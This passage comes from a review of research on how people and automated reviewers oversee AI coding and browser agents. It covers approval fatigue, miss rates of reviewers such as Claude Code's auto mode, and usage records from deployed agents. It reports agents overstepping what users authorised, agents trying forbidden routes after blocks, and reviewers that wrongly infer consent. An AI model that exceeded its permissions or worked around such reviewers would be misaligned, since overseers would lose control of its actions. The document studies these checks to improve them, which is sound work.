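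When a task has four gaps, a question that finds a new one gains 0.3 plus 0.25, and a question that doesn't loses 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding a new gap, *p*, satisfies 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 15%. This low threshold suits tasks that are full of gaps, but an agent that kept to it in ordinary work could ask five or six useless questions for every useful one.

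Separate models were each trained on 120 tasks of one type, either database or coding. Elfeki and colleagues report that on 30 new tasks of the same type, Ask-F1 rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for coding, and pass rates also rose. Training on one type also improved the questions models asked on the other. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to notice when they cannot resolve a doubt alone. But the same Llama model answered questions in both types of task, so some of the transfer may come from learning how to phrase questions for it.

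Other researchers try to make agents ask fewer but more useful questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to favour questions that are relevant and that a user can answer. On vague coding tasks, it matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method that selects questions whose answers would change the program, and reports that these questions are better targeted than those Claude Code asks when using the same underlying model.

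The best evidence that such training helps real people comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. Recovery rose from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. The trained model did no better than the original without questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from better guessing.

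Then 76 people tried to reproduce pictures they could see, in 456 sessions split between the original and trained models. With the trained model, they got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time. But the model asked a question every turn until the person chose to stop, so the study tested its choice of questions, not its ability to decide when to stop. In simulations where the trained models could make that decision, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less of the missing detail.

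### A helper with the solution in hand

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets people help in more ways than answering questions. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a model called the orchestrator that directs other agents, which browse the web, write code and handle files. The orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them a step, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

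The orchestrator first asks about anything unclear, then shows the user a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps, and work starts only after the user accepts them. Later, the user can pause the agents, take over the browser and hand it back.

Every action also passes through an approval system. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or buy a pizza, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

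Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with a simulated user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of problems for general assistants. GPT-4o powered both the agents and the user, but the user also had a person's notes on how to solve each task. The agents completed 30.3% of tasks without the user and 51.9% with it. They asked for help in 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those tasks. When the user was a stronger model without notes, the agents completed 42.6% of tasks and asked for help in 4.3%.

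The agents asked for help in 10% of tasks, so their questions could account for at most 10 points of the nearly 22-point gain with the notes. The helper also commented on the plans, and it gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, when the agents had none. The notes often contained the correct answer. The researchers told the helper not to reveal it, but it did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves.

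Mozannar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the value of human help, since a real person can step in at any time. That would be true of a person who knew how to solve the task, but most people who give an agent a task don't have a worked solution.

### Slow, mistaken and absent helpers

Simulated helpers usually reply at once, but a real colleague may be in a meeting and answer late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how a late answer affects the agent's success if it keeps working in the meantime. They left one piece of information out of a task and supplied it after the agent had taken a set share of the actions the task normally takes. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries on a set of short tool-use tasks.

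| When the answer arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly everything it does, whereas one that lacks a data source can work on other parts of the task or find the source itself. Some of these figures rest on only a handful of tasks. In the coding tasks of Gulati et al., supplying a missing rule after 90% of the work still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, so they overstate the result when they say that any answer in the second half is worse than none. An agent that pauses for the answer avoids the wasted work but makes no progress on the task until the colleague replies.

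Agents also often ask late. In 300 sessions where they could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Simulated helpers are also rarely wrong. A manual check in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents using apps for a simulated user, found four incorrect replies out of 312. If a colleague gave the right answer nine times out of ten, an agent that asked about all four gaps in a HiL-Bench task would get four correct answers only 66% of the time. The agent might do better by checking surprising answers against the code or the database, but it has no reason to do so in HiL-Bench, where the tool's answers are authoritative.

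If nobody replies, a reliable agent should stop and report what it is missing. HiL-Bench gives no credit for this. When agents have no tool for asking questions, an agent that explains why it can't finish is marked as a failure, the same as one that invents an answer.

A person may also become annoyed and stop answering. M R and colleagues trained a second model with simulated users whose patience ran out, but it recovered less than the model trained with patient users when both were tested with impatient ones (66% against 69% with the same limit on questions). The researchers chose the rule for when a simulated user loses patience without data on when people give up.

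Real people accept some interruptions. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets. Several wanted more questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get all the questions at once, which HiL-Bench's one-answer rule penalises. Half thought approving items for a shopping cart was unnecessary, though participants wanted to approve payments. One noticed the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway.

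## Experiments with people who supervise agents

Human supervisors, unlike the simulated colleagues in benchmarks, often make mistakes. Several experiments have measured how often they miss errors, usually by planting one in an agent's work and counting how many people catch it.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside research company. They worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study, approving or refusing its actions one at a time. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it.

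The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but most of the failures must have another cause, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. The decline may also be partly due to which testers reached the later prompts, since those who approve everything quickly get through more of them. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

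### What a second check would add

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Reviewer stopped it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

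If either the reviewer or the tester could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would have stopped alone, and the testers would have had to answer every prompt. The reviewer would have caught 800 of the 910 commands that the testers let through.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to catch the same commands as the reviewer. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer also stopped, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. Multiplying the miss rates of the two checks therefore overestimates the benefit of using both. Because six is a small number, the true share of the reviewer's misses that testers would stop could plausibly be anywhere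 from about 2% to 11%. It could also be lower in practice, since people who know that a reviewer is checking the same commands may look less carefully.

The result would be much worse if people had the final say on whatever the reviewer blocked. If they answered as they did in the experiment, they would release 800 of the 937 blocked commands. This matters because Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and the software returns to ordinary approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People would probably take more care over a rare request that came with a warning, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To carry out such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

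The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than programmers are at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command in a test environment had no consequences for them. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. But the gap between the testers and the reviewer is too wide for the setting to explain easily. Even if programmers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the reviewer's rate.

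Anthropic was also testing its own product, on the kind of command the product is meant to block. A programmer has a better chance of catching commands that are dangerous only because of something she knows and the reviewer doesn't, such as which of two folders holds the only copy of her data. Apollo Research, an outside company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while improving the reviewer, but the reviewer also got better on a set Anthropic had not seen.

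### Blocking harmless actions

Anthropic's experiment compared people and software only on dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it blocks harmless commands, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that rate. The nearest figure is from the company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block. If each session had 100 reviewed actions and blocks occurred independently, that would be about one block per 1,000 actions. The rate would be higher if blocks came in clusters, and it presumably includes some correct blocks.

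In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for an automated gate they built. Their software records where the contents of each file came from and compares each proposed action with what the user allowed. With a small Llama model as the agent, the gate reduced runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120. In another 120 runs where nothing was wrong, completed tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the software's record of the agent's actions was incomplete and the gate blocked every doubtful case, only 77% of harmless runs finished.

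In a separate check, the gate raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless requests, or about 4%. That rate is low when half the requests are dangerous, as in this test. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the gate would raise about 40 false alarms for each dangerous request, and users would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The harmless requests in the test were matched to dangerous ones, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower.

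### Approving the plan or the steps

Asking people about fewer, larger decisions might hold their attention better. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues suggested having people approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions, though a rejection doesn't show that the person found a real mistake.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of approval. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it began. Separately, about half checked each step and could approve it, ask for a change or choose the action themselves. The table shows how often the agent reached a correct result.

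| | Agent carried out the steps alone | Person checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences is statistically significant, but the effects on individual tasks went in opposite directions. In a currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10 to 13% succeeded when they could edit it. In an alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. In a travel task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. Having people check each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

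People who approve plans need to recognise bad ones, but the participants in the study by He et al. mostly did not. When asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, only 3 to 21% of those who could not edit the plans distrusted the faulty ones, depending on the task and on whether they also checked the steps. Being involved in planning or execution did not make participants' trust more accurate, but it made the work more demanding and lowered their confidence.

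GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared. A current agent would write fewer faulty plans, so people would have fewer errors to correct and would be more likely to make a good plan worse. The results therefore favour checking the steps where the agent is likely to go wrong, rather than inviting people to rewrite every plan.

Changing when agents consult people may also do little to help them correct the problems they see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on whether they could correct them.

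### Sharing control of a browser

A person can also share the work with the agent instead of approving it. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension in which the agent highlights and explains its next action, then runs it after five seconds unless the person objects. As in Magentic-UI, the person can take over and later hand control back, and the agent sees what they did.

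They tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person and Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took 15% of the steps, usually because the agent was stuck or had clicked something obviously wrong. But they still had to watch the rest, so counting steps underestimates their effort. With the weaker Llama model, the person and agent together completed fewer tasks than a person working alone.

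The participants were three of the study's authors, who knew the tool and had good reason to pay attention. A person and the agent together scored 95%, against 89% for a person alone, a difference of less than two tasks out of 27. The study is good evidence that an attentive expert can correct a mediocre agent's mistakes, but weak evidence that the two together do better than the expert alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) cite as background in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. That can happen when people overrule an AI that is right, as He and colleagues' participants did when they edited good plans. A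 checkpoint where either the person or the AI can stop an action avoids this problem, because it catches at least as many dangerous actions as the better of the two would alone, but it also combines the false alarms of both.

Supervising an agent can also help people when they themselves are at risk of being misled. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks themselves on websites designed to manipulate them, and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They let the video play to approve an action and skipped ahead to reject it. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped participants avoid the manipulation, but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

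### Checking finished work

Many programmers review an agent's work only after it has finished, when the work seems complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

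Participants readily noticed faults when the check failed, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are confident is a poor way to find out whether they have checked properly. Time spent was a better sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

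Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed. The share of hidden defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their average confidence hardly changed. Such feedback is a promising way to keep reviewers alert, but every participant received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

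The other result suggests, at most, that seeing an agent fail makes people careful for a few minutes. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

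### Prompts that help people catch errors

An approval prompt can omit the detail that makes an action wrong. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor a summary of some invoices that contains only the totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

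The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
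| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information so that each statement linked to the recorded events behind it may also have helped. It reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the arranged version did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

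Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had more reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and they made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get tired. Neither condition holds for a programmer at work. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, reading the full log instead of the short description would add about 37 minutes, so fuller prompts are practical only when there are few of them.

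Interrupting people also helps, but most still notice nothing wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of warning among 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of people noticed anything wrong after a single notice at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer and 25.0% when an alert stopped them at a suspicious one. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the precision of these figures is uncertain. The alert worked best where the answer was easy to check. It also needs software that can recognise a suspicious answer, and it may be better for that software to block the action.

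Participants who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after the session, and some took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". More than 90% of those who noticed a problem with the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers did not test whether they were.

### Prompts that mainly make people feel better

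A long record of an agent's work may not help the person supervising it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI. One participant believed a log entry that said three items were in a shopping cart, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, contradicted or unknown. It also listed the agent's assumptions, and it linked both the requirements and the assumptions to the relevant screenshots.

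Another 12 people used the old and new displays to judge whether an agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

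When participants did find an error, the new display reduced the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that the green check marks caused this rise, because they followed the agent's own reasoning and so could mark an unmet requirement as met. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but saving about 40 seconds does not make up for leaving errors undetected and making people more confident in wrong answers.

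Progress updates can have a similar effect on trust. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 employees of a car company gave spoken requests to an assistant in a model car. One version of the assistant announced its plan and each result as it worked, while the other acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until the end. Both versions took 26 seconds for shorter tasks and 45 for longer ones.

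People rated the version that gave updates 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale. They also found it slightly less taxing and trusted it 0.3 points more. These are good reasons to give updates, but the study did not measure whether people caught mistakes. Both versions followed a script and reached the same results, so the version people trusted more was no more reliable.

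## Usage records from deployed agents

The people in these experiments worked on tasks that researchers chose for them. Companies that run agents also have records of people doing their own work, sometimes covering millions of sessions. From these records, a company can count how often people approved, refused or interrupted an action, but not how often they should have. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic knew which command was dangerous because it had planted it.

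### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow its sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but could examine each call only in isolation.

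At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts.

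Anthropic attributes both trends to a single change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

The figures don't show that practice causes this change. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users were probably unlike ordinary users from the start. They may also have taken on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they didn't watch the agent more closely.

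Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that in 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

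Most turns are also too short to need much watching, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models were released, which suggests that it came from users handing over bigger jobs as well as from better agents.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Unlike HiL-Bench, real work has no list of gaps to check the questions against. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

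### How a model classified a million tool calls

In customer-built agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications by reading each tool call with the surrounding instructions and conversation. It estimated whether a person was involved, whether the action could be undone, and how risky it was. It could also answer that the context was insufficient. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

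In manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, the records of an agent that screens users' posts for abuse are full of text written by people who are not directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But the method can also miss people, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic cannot see.

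Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. In one group of tool calls, agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic does not know whether any of the trades took place. It suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where an early mistake can spoil the most work.

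Although the 0.8% figure is low for a single action, the chance of an irreversible action is higher over a whole task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs. Nearly half the sampled tool calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times and can usually undo each edit. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher rate. The two percentages also don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible actions in particular.

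### What a high approval rate can prove

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts about a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The 93% and 97% rates may cover different users or kinds of prompt, so the increase is not good evidence that people became less careful.

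Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users treat the harmless prompts alike. If one user catches every dangerous prompt and the other catches none, their approval rates will differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Both rates could be about 97%, because people also refuse harmless actions they find unnecessary or badly timed. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as in the experiment with paid testers.

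The high approval rate is better evidence about the burden prompts place on users. If users approve 97 of every 100 prompts, most of the interruptions change nothing. They may still be worthwhile if the other three include a serious mistake.

A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it over any of them, so the rejection rate for plans can be high even if people pay no more attention to larger decisions. If a plan had 16 independent choices and the user found each one acceptable 97% of the time, the user would accept the whole plan 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time and reject it the other 39%. Real plans vary in length and their choices are not independent, so this calculation shows only that the two rates are compatible with equal care.

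The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. In all, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands.

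In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run every command beginning with "python" without approval. Requiring approval for each action therefore does not ensure that a person sees each one, because some users turn off the prompts for dangerous commands as well as harmless ones.

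### How an automated reviewer replaces most prompts

During 2026, the makers of several coding agents began to send most of these decisions to an automated reviewer. The designs are similar. Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little harm, and the reviewer examines the rest before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the rules allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later.

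Claude Code's reviewer checks whether the user authorized an action, as well as whether it is dangerous. If someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for instance, the reviewer should block it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic found that on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both checks together.

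At that rate, false alarms would still outnumber real ones, as they would with Hossain and colleagues' gate. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones in every 10,000. But a blocked action normally goes back to the agent with an explanation and an instruction to find a safer way, so most false alarms lead the agent to try again and don't interrupt anyone.

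The figure of eight assumes that the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

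A reviewer with a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had switched prompts off, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment with paid testers suggests that such careful users are uncommon.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit certain files and run local commands. Its reviewer, Auto-review, examines only requests to act outside those limits. In an example based on Trębacz and colleagues' records from inside OpenAI, Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

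The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports more frequent blocks. Its reviewer stops about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

| Product | What the reviewer checks | Reported blocks | When a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions other than reading files or editing the project | 0.4% of harmless actions | When Claude asks, or after repeated blocks |
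| Codex | Requests to act outside the sandbox | About 1% of requests | About 3 in 10,000 actions |
| Cursor | Actions that the user's rules and the sandbox don't cover | About 4% of checked actions | At least once in 7% of conversations |

These rates don't show which reviewer is the strictest, because each product sends its reviewer a different selection of actions. A reviewer that sees only unusual requests would probably block a larger share of them. OpenAI also found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions users want, but some of those users may have approved actions they shouldn't have.

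After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and Codex has a similar stop. These measures keep an agent from trying one forbidden route after another. If no user is present, Claude Code shuts down instead. But the handover gives the user a difficult job of the kind Bainbridge described. The agent may have worked alone for an hour, and the user has to judge an action that a reviewer has repeatedly refused, without having followed the work that led to it.

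Automated review quickly became a standard setting. OpenAI released Auto-review as an option in April 2026, and Cursor has made its own reviewer the default for new users. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers could still choose, but Anthropic planned to change their default too after notifying their administrators.

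Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This increase mostly reflects the removal of approval prompts. The customers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic also describe when they bring back manual checks. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. One at the self-driving company Nuro checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and another at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they may not be typical, but all three kept human approval for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo.

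### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared real sessions run under manual approval with those run under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that deletions the user had ordered would not count against the agent. Anthropic found harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones. The rate was also lower in automated sessions at every other level of severity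 tested.

The difference could come from the users rather than the reviewer, because users chose the mode themselves and nobody assigned it at random. They also had reasons to avoid auto mode for risky work. If others, like the Gusto engineer, switched to manual approval whenever they touched live systems, the manual group would contain more sessions that could cause serious harm. But automated sessions tend to run longer without a pause, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and should have made auto mode look worse.

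The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged, because they cover only flagged sessions. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24 of them. If the system flagged 1,000 automated sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions in either mode, so readers cannot rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

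The grading model may also share blind spots with the reviewer. If both classify a harmful action as acceptable, the reviewer allows it and the grader doesn't count it as a failure. This would hide some of auto mode's failures while leaving most of the failures under manual approval visible. People could measure the effect by grading a random sample from each mode without knowing which mode it came from.

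The experiment with paid testers, which did not have these problems, pointed in the same direction, so auto mode probably prevents some harm that users would have approved. But the comparison is poor evidence of how much harm it prevents. Anthropic could get a better estimate by giving auto mode to a random half of the customers who don't yet have it and counting serious harm in all their sessions. Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) calls for the same caution, because the most active programmers may have been the first to turn it on.

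### Human involvement after the agent has finished

A person who no longer approves an agent's individual commands can still review the resulting code. Public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, give a rough idea of how often this happens. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, examined 268 accepted pull requests written by agents, all in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars from other users. A human reviewer appeared in the record of 45.5% of them. This figure probably underestimates how often anyone looked at the code, since the person who accepted it may have read it without leaving a formal review, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read it.

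Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that projects accepted agents' security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. People could be saving their attention for risky changes, although a long review may be mostly waiting, and rejection was more closely linked to signs of complexity, such as a long title, than to words about security.

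Google reports that AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that engineers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but that people remain involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the agent or contribute to the work.

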